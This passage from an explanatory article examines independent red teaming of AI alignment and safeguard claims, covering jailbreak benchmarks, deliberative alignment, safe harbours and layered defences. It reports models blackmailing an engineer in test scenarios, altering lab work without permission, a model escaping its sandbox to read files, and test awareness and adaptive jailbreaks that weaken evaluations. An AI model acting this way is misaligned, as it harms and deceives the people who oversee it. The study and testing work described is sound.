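# Independent adversarial testing of AI alignment claims

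## What developers claim about their models, and who tests the claims

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report describing the tests it ran on the model and their results. A launch post then summarizes the report in a few sentences, claiming, for example, that the model is the best-behaved so far or that it resists attempts to misuse it. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from tests that the developer ran or commissioned. In independent adversarial testing, outsiders check the claims by trying to make the model behave in ways that contradict them.

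Red teaming, the field's main term, means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. A bank about to put a chatbot on its website might ask six employees to spend a day trying to make it reveal another customer's balance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and later recounted the term's history. It comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and reached AI through cybersecurity. In cybersecurity the red team's job is fairly clear, which is to get into the network. The job is less clear with a language model, and the workshop's participants acknowledged that nobody had yet settled on best practices. CSET also warned that people often take "we red-teamed it" as an assurance of safety, although a red team can prove only that a weakness exists, not that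 there are none.

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. If a school's AI homework tutor is instructed not to write essays for pupils, a pupil who finds a wording that produces the essay anyway has jailbroken it. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Some tricks fall outside the scale, such as getting Claude to reveal its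 standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes anyway. Whether someone has "really" jailbroken a model therefore depends partly on which of the developer's rules count.

Developers make two sorts of claim that red teams can test. An alignment claim is that a model itself tends to act as its developers intend, including when it is not watched. For example, a developer might claim that an AI assistant with access to a family's email will not snoop in it while booking their flights. A safeguard claim is that a model and the filters around it will withstand users who try to misuse it, such as a shop's promise that its chatbot will not hand out discount codes, however cleverly customers ask. The filters are often safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Either claim can be true when the other is false, because a well-meaning model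 can still be tricked, and a model with bad tendencies can sit behind filters that no user ever gets past.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes separate claims about the model's safeguards and its alignment. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also as better aligned. For the safeguard claim, OpenAI cited offline tests and jailbreak testing by insiders and outsiders. For the alignment claim, it cited a new set of evaluations and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence for each claim does not support the other. OpenAI also reported that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers.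 This complicates the alignment evidence, because the flag count is only as reliable as the flagging system's ability to detect misbehaviour.

### The four parts of a testable claim

To be testable, a claim about an AI model needs four parts: a property, conditions, an adversary and evidence. For example, nobody can test the claim that a bicycle lock is "secure", but they can test the claim that it "holds for five minutes against a thief with hand tools, in our laboratory's trials". The second claim states the property (the lock holds), the conditions (five minutes), the adversary (a thief with hand tools) and the evidence (the trials).

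OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim more or less specifies a property, conditions, an adversary and evidence. The property is refusing forbidden help with cyberattacks. The conditions are that the model itself does the refusing, since OpenAI credited the figure to training and not to the classifiers it runs as a further layer. The adversary is whoever wrote the jailbreaks, and the evidence is a pass rate on the company's own set. An outsider can question each part, for example by asking whether anyone wrote the jailbreaks with Astra in mind and how hard they tried. "Astra is robust" would be too vague to question in this way.

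### "Saturated" benchmarks in 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, a training method it had used on its o-series reasoning models. It wrote in the announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), that its o1 model "saturates many of our hardest safety evaluations". A model saturates a test when it scores so near the top that the test can no longer be used to tell a good model from a better one.

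The method in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) has two stages. In the first, the researchers show requests and OpenAI's written safety rules to a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. The model reasons about the rules and answers, and a second model, acting as judge, keeps the good answers. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason from them. In the second stage, the judge scores new answers, and those scores guide further training. The judge does not see the reasoning behind these answers, because the researchers did not want to encourage deceptive reasoning.

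These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

| Test | GPT-4o (older model) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations from a public collection | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Difficult requests for forbidden content, from OpenAI's own traffic | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of known jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| XSTest, harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0.88 | 0.93 |

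Despite the name "deliberative alignment", the tests by Guan and colleagues measured whether o1 followed OpenAI's content policy, refusing what the policy forbids and answering what it allows. The results support a safeguard claim about the model on its own. Guan and colleagues claimed no more than that, and closed by warning that more capable models could develop goals their developers never intended.

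o1 did "saturate" the test on toxic conversations, but GPT-4o had nearly done so already. The jailbreak test combines 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques, making 2,100 prompts, and its score counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. On this demanding measure, o1 scored 0.88, a large improvement that still left room for more. Because the jailbreaks sometimes caused the automatic grader to make mistakes, OpenAI also had 35 trained reviewers grade the answers. They gave o1 0.92 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no deliberative alignment, 0.90. o1 did better on the jailbreak test when the researchers allowed it more computing time to think.

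The best evidence for the method came from a smaller experiment. The researchers trained a reduced version of o1-mini using only safety examples that were undisguised and in English, then tested it on disguised and foreign-language requests. It scored 0.97 on the disguised requests, compared with 0.65 for a model without the safety training, and did as well as a model trained on all the safety examples. The training evidently generalized to kinds of requests it had not included.

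StrongREJECT collects common attacks from the research literature. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the work was good, pointed out that those jailbreaks were designed against models that do not use deliberative alignment. He expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought, and added that OpenAI was well aware of the issue. An attack designed against the particular defence being tested is called an adaptive attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) reports that Kuo and colleagues produced one for reasoning models in 2025, which cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% across models including o1 and o3. The 98% and the 0.88 come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but a high score against existing attacks turned out to be a poor guide to how well a model would resist new ones.

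### A blackmail rate of zero

Anthropic's best-known alignment claim concerns a blackmail test that began as a demonstration. In 2025 the company placed AI models in a fictional firm, where they learned that an engineer was about to take them offline and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest. Anthropic called a companion scenario, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". A member of its alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because the test was built to alarm people, it may not be the right one for reassuring them.

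Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) claims that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on a blackmail evaluation and never engages in blackmail. According to a footnote, six models scored 0: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and the three versions of Opus from 4.5 to 4.7. Sonnet 4.5 had a rate well under 1%. Anthropic adds in the footnote that results on more recent models "may be confounded" by information about the test in the pre-training corpus, the text from which a model first learns. The blackmail story had been widely reported, so a model may behave well on the test because it has already read about it.

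*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds a second worry about the start of the list. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test. In the researchers' experiments, that kind of training lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour on separate audits. They called it risky because it makes the test worse at detecting the underlying problem while leaving most of that problem in place.

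The researchers argue that the improvement is still real, citing a different kind of training. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation to misbehave only cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This matched their best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The models in these experiments had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so leaked information cannot explain the gain. Anthropic has used such methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. The experiments are decent evidence that training changed something general, but they do not show how much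 of a given score of zero comes from the training and how much from the leak.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model shows test awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects it is being evaluated. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes the model as "substantially more aligned than its predecessor". In the same document, Anthropic declined to publish full results on an expanded version of the blackmail tests, because the model had shown many clear signs of knowing that they were tests and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (passage reproduced in Willison, 2025). The following year, the same model was first on the list of perfect scores. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, had a similar reservation about that model's low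 rates of deception.

In full, the claim is that the models do not commit blackmail (property) in a small family of fictional office dramas (conditions), with pressure from the story but no human attacker (adversary), by the developer's own count (evidence). Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in a different scenario, a simulated AI laboratory where they were likely to object to an experiment. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2, although all four have a blackmail score of 0. In their favour, they told the team what they had done, and none of the Claude models sabotaged the work in secret. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and tuned the scenario on a few models, including Opus 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary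 use.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that a 0% score reflects their current tests and does not guarantee the same result in all possible situations. The company also conceded that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* left out these caveats and reported that "the problem is now considered solved".

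### Who does the testing

In general, the more independent testers are of the developer, the less access they get and the later they get it.

The developer's internal team usually has full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that make up the model), training data and unfinished versions, and tests it throughout training and afterward. Much of this testing is now automated. SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time on Claude Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8, but that the company admitted the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real use.

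Contracted experts, such as Apollo Research, typically get private access to a nearly finished model for a limited time before launch. Their findings can embarrass the developer. An outside partner found Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

The main government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They get access under agreements with the companies, sometimes before release, and may work on safeguards alongside the developer's engineers. OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary and says the results include joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

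Bug-bounty hunters, who report flaws for a reward, generally test a product from the outside with its safeguards running, at a time and under rules that the developer sets. The public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. That averages one every 36 seconds, so many of them must have been very short or automated. The hunters found two jailbreaks that worked on a specific task but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

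Members of the public who attack a model without the developer's invitation have the same access as any customer, starting at launch. One such attacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Three positions

Advocates of open testing argue that a developer should let outsiders attack a model, including outsiders it did not choose, before it announces success. They say a company that picks its own testers and conditions mostly finds the failures it already thought to look for.

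Defenders of selected testing prefer to give vetted experts and institutes deep access to models, and to limit each claim to what was tested. They argue that opening a dangerous model to everyone would reveal its weaknesses to the people its safeguards are meant to stop.

Others think jailbreaks are the wrong test of alignment. They argue that what a user can trick a model into doing shows little about what it would do of its own accord, and that a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

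## The case for outside testing before any claim of success

Developers usually announce their claims before outsiders try to disprove them, as OpenAI did with o1. Advocates of open testing would reverse the order. They cite an old lesson from cryptography, the developer's commercial interest, and the large number of potential testers outside any one company. These arguments differ in strength, and they do not all support the same demand.

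### Authors rarely break their own defences

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, amateur or expert, can devise an algorithm that he himself cannot break. The hard part, he said, is devising one that nobody else can break, and the only proof of that is years of analysis by the best people in the field. The writer Cory Doctorow named the adage in 2004, but Charles Babbage had noticed the same misplaced confidence among code-makers in 1864. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted an example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann invented a cipher that he thought would defeat government intelligence agencies. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

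Schneier complained that designers make ciphers they cannot break and then offer their own failure as evidence that the ciphers are secure. That failure mostly measures how good the designer is at breaking things, so Schneier first asks anyone with a new security system what else they have broken. By that test, a safety team that fails to break its own model has earned some trust if it regularly breaks other companies' models, but hardly any if it has no such record.

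Research on adversarial examples shows how outside testing can overturn claims of success. These are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers published one defence after another, each tested by the people who proposed it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported attacks that got past seven of them. All seven made the standard attacks fail without making the classifier itself much harder to fool, and their developers had mistaken the failure of those attacks for strength.

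By 2020 the field expected researchers to design adaptive attacks against their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the paper concluded that such attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

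This is the best evidence the advocates have. The defences' authors were competent and had the 2018 results as a warning, yet their own testing still missed the flaws. But Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the whole field. Their conclusion about automation also predates language models that can write attacks, and developers now automate much of their attack testing. And the people who broke these defences were small groups of specialists studying published work in detail, not entrants in a public contest. The record therefore supports giving expert outsiders plenty of access at least as strongly as it supports inviting a crowd.

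### Commercial interest and weight of numbers

A launch post that claims a model is safe is also an advertisement for it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that reports of internal red teaming earn limited trust because outsiders mostly cannot reproduce them and the company has its own incentives. Outside testers do not solve this if the company picks them, because an auditor chosen by the client has a well-known conflict of interest. The paper quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which said that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".

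A developer's stake in a result is a good reason to check it, but not to assume that it is false. A team that keeps testing and fixing while the results are bad, and stops when they turn good, will publish a flattering number in good faith. Developers also decide what goes in the headline, and Anthropic left the main caveat about its perfect blackmail scores to a footnote. But developers do publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5.1 sandbox incident.

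A company's own team may be too small, and its members too alike, to foresee what people worldwide will try. Longpre and colleagues listed weaknesses that outside researchers had found in models already on the market. Some appeared only in languages that are scarce in training text, and others could be exploited through ordinary persuasion. Researchers also found ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service without the developer noticing.

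Having many testers does not guarantee that they try different attacks. Schneier (1998), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest add up to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. The same question applies to the 1,000 hours of attacks in Anthropic's Fable 5 bounty.

### What should wait, and for whom

The call to let outsiders go first can mean three different things, with very different costs.

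The mildest form of outside testing is a check on the wording. Before publishing, the developer shows its tests, results and draft claim to someone who has no stake in the launch and is free to object. This might take a few days, and it reveals nothing to the public. Such a check could have improved the word "saturates" in OpenAI's announcement. Mowshowitz found the weakness in OpenAI's jailbreak test using only the published paper.

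A stronger demand is that developers hold an open trial before claiming a model is robust. The developer releases the model without commenting on its robustness and gives anyone a fixed period to attack it. It then publishes a claim that takes account of what the attackers found. Sales go ahead as normal during the trial, so the delay mainly affects marketing.

The strongest demand is that developers hold an open trial before releasing the product. Of the three, only this one lets a crowd find flaws before ordinary users encounter them. It is also the most expensive, because it delays revenue, and it exposes an unproven model to strangers. The case for it is best when the developer plans to let people download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, because nobody can recall or repair a model that thousands of people have already copied.

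The arguments so far support different steps on this scale. The history of broken defences is a strong reason for an expert to check the wording. The argument from numbers, if it holds, is a reason to run an open trial before making the claim. Neither justifies holding back the release. For that, an advocate has to show that the harm done between launch and discovery would be grave and hard to undo, which is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but not for one that might write rude lyrics.

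An open trial also has to be well designed, and Schneier thought most were not. In 1998 he called cracking contests, in which a company offers a prize to anyone who defeats its product, a terrible way to demonstrate security. He argued that the rules are usually arbitrary, that nobody controls how much competent work goes in, and that the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, he estimated, $10,000 pays for two weeks of a skilled analyst's time, barely enough to start on the code. The designers of a cipher called FEAL held a contest in the mid-1980s that nobody won, yet cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher with their own methods. Schneier did allow exceptions. For his own cipher, Twofish, he and his co-designers published everything and offered $10,000 for the best criticism from anybody else, without defining in advance what would count as winning. An AI developer that copied him would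 describe its safeguards in full and pay for the most damaging finding of any kind. Few companies would gladly publish such a description, since attackers could use it too.

### The public jailbreakers

Much of the outside testing that reaches the news is done by people no developer invited. The best known uses the name Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a text on X that got the model past its restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). Until OpenAI blocked the text, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT to get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. Two years later, a headline from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, made a similar claim about a much stronger model,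 though Anthropic disputes it.

Pliny publishes working jailbreaks, a collection of templates for making them, and the standing instructions companies give their chatbots. He also runs a Discord community where others trade methods. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a December 2025 podcast interview, put the community's membership at 40,000. He and a colleague, John V, lead a smaller group, BT6, whose 28 members they vet for skill and integrity.

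He gave mixed reasons for jailbreaking models. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat, adding that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over the companies' money and researchers. He wanted people to see what the models could really do and to conclude that guardrails and filters are largely futile. He also wanted companies to take the "chains" off, partly to make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He described jailbreaking as a public service as well, because it finds holes that companies can patch, but patching strengthens the guardrails he wanted removed. His experience also did not fully support his claim that guardrails are futile, since he named models with strict content filters as the hardest to jailbreak.

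Pliny's views only partly support the case that developers should test in the open before claiming success. The Latent Space page, which sets out his and John V's opinions, calls guardrails "security theater" and places real safety work in the physical world. On that view, a model that withstood all their attacks would be no safer for it. They do insist on openness, and BT6 is not interested in work whose data it cannot publish. By the attackers' account, Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty amid a dispute over software bugs, faulty judging, shifting goals and his demand that the company release the data.

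Mowshowitz comes closer to the advocates' position but does not quite take it. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, he predicted new jailbreaks against o1 but did not ask OpenAI to let jailbreakers test the model before its announcement. He thought OpenAI's method would help a well-aligned model follow its rules more carefully, but would only help a badly aligned one "to do the wrong thing". This worried him more than jailbreaks did, and jailbreakers could not have settled it. A public trial in which people try to talk a chatbot out of its rules tests a safeguard claim, but provides much less evidence about an alignment claim.

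### Attention-seekers and easy targets

Sceptics of public jailbreaking say that people like Pliny want attention and target whatever is easiest to break. They have a point, since Pliny named GPT-4o as one of the easiest models, and what his jailbreak unlocked there was hardly alarming. It would score very low on a severity scale like Anthropic's.

An attacker's motive has no bearing on whether an attack works, and anyone can check a published jailbreak by trying it. The wish for attention may even help, because it draws attackers to the newest and most praised model, whose claims most need testing. Companies are partly to blame when researchers choose easy targets. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers who are unsure how a company will react have an incentive to study mild attacks and avoid dangerous ones.

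Self-appointed attackers are good at refuting a claim, and they do it for free, but if they find nothing, they may simply have been busy elsewhere. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person who broke into his home and stole a book from the shelf. If nobody did, that would not show that the house was secure, since perhaps no competent burglar had heard of the offer. A developer that wants outsiders to support a claim therefore has to recruit skilled attackers, pay them properly and keep track of what they tried.

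### Safe harbours

Whoever they are, outsiders who attack a model to test a claim usually break its terms of service in the process. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies and put together what they knew about researchers losing their accounts:

| Company | Known to have suspended accounts over public-interest research | Explained its enforcement decisions to users | Had an appeals process |
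|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" kept most of the suspensions it reported anonymous to protect the researchers, so readers have to take them on trust. The one case it described is that of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning, which cost him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. The company warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Some companies already promised not to pursue security researchers, but the promises covered traditional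 flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts, not jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. In the United States, a company can sue over unauthorised access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over the circumvention of technical locks under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OpenAI had already alleged, in defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Under the proposal, the company would waive such claims and would not be the only judge of good faith. Protection would depend on researchers' conduct, so a student could qualify as easily as a professor, and a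 criminal would gain nothing by claiming to do research. But a company can waive only its own claims. Prosecutors could still act, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

The technical half is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, and it is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may type the same thing. Longpre and colleagues proposed two solutions. A university or non-profit could vouch for its researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts, much as the University of Michigan already acted as go-between for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process and restore the accounts of honest researchers. Under either option, the company could not restrict a study because the findings might hurt its interests.

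In return, researchers could test only the systems that the rules cover and would have to report flaws promptly. They would have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Before Longpre and colleagues published their proposal, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The proposal covered only models already on the market, so it would not require a company to delay an announcement, but it would make it safer for outsiders to contradict the announcement afterwards.

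### From safe harbours to flaw reports

A year later, Longpre and another group of co-authors went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows from how the software industry handles security bugs. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, together with rules of engagement, so that a developer can reproduce a reported failure and judge how urgent it is. They asked developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. They also proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' too.

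Bounties are the form of outside testing that developers have most visibly adopted. Even a public bounty, like Anthropic's on Fable 5, rewards only the findings the developer chooses. A programme that followed the 2025 model would accept a report of any serious flaw at any time, including one the company would rather not hear about.

Protection for uninvited testers still looks uncertain. Pliny, one such tester, told VentureBeat in 2024 that AI companies had warned him but never banned him. In May 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #168*, an issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI had permanently banned Pliny. Mowshowitz gave no reason for the ban and expected OpenAI to reverse it because somebody was already dealing with it. He thought Pliny had more or less earned the ban, but also that "of course you shouldn't ban Pliny" and that a ban would not keep Pliny out if he wanted to return.

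The 2024 proposal would have given Pliny the right to appeal, but he might not have won. To qualify for its protection, researchers must report a flaw to the company and keep the details private for about 90 days, whereas Pliny publicly posted his GPT-4o jailbreak within four hours of the launch. Waiting would have given OpenAI time to fix the model, but it would also have left the company's launch claims unchallenged for three months.

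## The case for selected testers and limited claims

Pliny disclosed model failures to everyone at once, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prefer that vetted testers find them first, under an agreement about what the testers may publish. On this view, a developer can skip the public trial, fix the failures its chosen testers find, and release the model under monitoring, as long as it claims no more than the evidence supports.

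Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried to make a limited claim of this kind in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Alongside the report, Anthropic released one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The modest wording is part of the claim's appeal, but it also makes it hard to say what single discovery would prove the claim wrong.

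### Why keep the trial closed

The best reason to use selected testers and publish limited claims is that a public test of whether a model can help make weapons would give that help to anyone who wanted it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing what harmful biological information the company's model could produce. They used a private interface without the monitoring that covers the public product. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive and published only broad conclusions, including that models might soon endanger national security if developers took no precautions. Such a test needs a model with its protections off and testers who can tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible.

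Jailbreaks pose a similar problem. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warned that exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. Some public trials are still possible. Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its filters and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The entrants faced a guarded model throughout, and the company could study their methods before deciding what to publish.

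Developers also worry that an unreleased model could be stolen or copied. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, and a rival can train its own model on the answers it collects. Ahmad and colleagues added that early access gives a head start to testers with their own research or business interests. These are good reasons to limit who gets deep access, but weaker reasons to prevent testing through the chat window, where the weights stay on the company's servers and the company plans to sell the same access to everyone within weeks.

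Testing also causes delay. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that external red teaming takes a lot of money and staff time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes current red teaming as a bottleneck that does not scale, and reports that the company trained a model to attack its other models and find weaknesses before wider release. Delay is mainly an argument against a public trial before release, since a company can postpone only the claim without delaying sales.

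The last reason comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the company restored a model it had withdrawn because of US export controls. Anthropic wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and compared jailbreaks to the flaws that turn up in all software. If that is right, the result of a contest to find *any* jailbreak is known in advance. A trial is more useful if it measures how much a jailbreak unlocks, how much work it took and how long it lasts.

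### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means combining several imperfect safety mechanisms so that together they make a model very difficult to misuse. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that is probably harmless but that the classifiers block to leave a margin for error. A narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and the most severe are universal. The company expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow ones. It aims, with its partners, to find the major ones before criminals do.

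Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies this approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, starting with assumptions about the attacker. After consulting outside experts, the company assumed that someone with basic scientific training would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The most dangerous jailbreak would therefore work on most questions in the field and still leave the answers detailed and accurate.

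The first barrier is prevention. Anthropic trains the model to refuse and adds classifiers as a safeguard. Customers can apply for an exemption if the classifiers would block their legitimate work, and staff vet applicants by hand.

The next step is to detect jailbreaks that get through. Slower, more powerful classifiers look for them afterwards, and contractors monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. A bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that the top prize equals $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours, about four times the rate that Schneier assumed for a good analyst in 1998. Anthropic had already offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, starting with researchers from an earlier programme, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a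 new bug bounty program*.

Finally, the company fixes the vulnerability, which it says it can often do within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, though a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months. To test the quick fix, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date and trained a classifier on machine-generated variations of the older attacks. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions on one set of advanced biology problems, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before.

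Most of the evidence that the first barrier is hard to cross comes from the public trial on chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Their answers scored below those of an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions, though Anthropic thought this was largely because they moved on as soon as an answer passed. In an earlier study with 405 invited attackers, more than 3,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's level of detail on most of the questions.

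Neither trial tested the system that Anthropic released. The production classifiers were smaller, and the company had set them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. When Anthropic tested the release version on attacks collected from the earlier bounty, it blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for its predecessor. But o1's jailbreak scores show that results on old attacks can reveal little about new ones. Anthropic's staff, outside partners and bounty hunters also attacked the release version or something close to it. They found several methods that worked, most of which badly degraded the answers, and the company says it had a remedy for each.

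### One day in five to ten

Anthropic drew a limited claim from all this. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This safeguard claim is unusually clear because Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would fail and predicted roughly how often.

Over a three-month weapons project, the upper end of that range allows between nine and eighteen days of access. These interruptions seriously hinder an attacker who needs new advice every time an experiment goes wrong, but are much less of a problem for one who can save up his questions for a day when he has access. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get most of the useful help in a short time and carry out the plan alone. It had no confident view on how likely this was, so it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and the claim depends heavily on that choice.

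The number is also a forecast rather than a measurement. Anthropic said that nobody could yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe by this route. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and the company itself interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely kinds of misuse. It conceded that stricter readings were possible. In a companion document, Anthropic called the question of which measures to apply to frontier models "far from solved".

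Outsiders could at least check the claim after release by logging the days on which a serious public jailbreak worked. The claim also relies on people like Pliny more than one might expect. When Anthropic considered the danger that a lone attacker would find a jailbreak and keep it secret, it argued that bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly would probably find the same hole before long, and the company could then close it. So the uninvited public also tests the system, but only after launch, when its findings help the company make repairs.

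### How OpenAI chooses and pays outside testers

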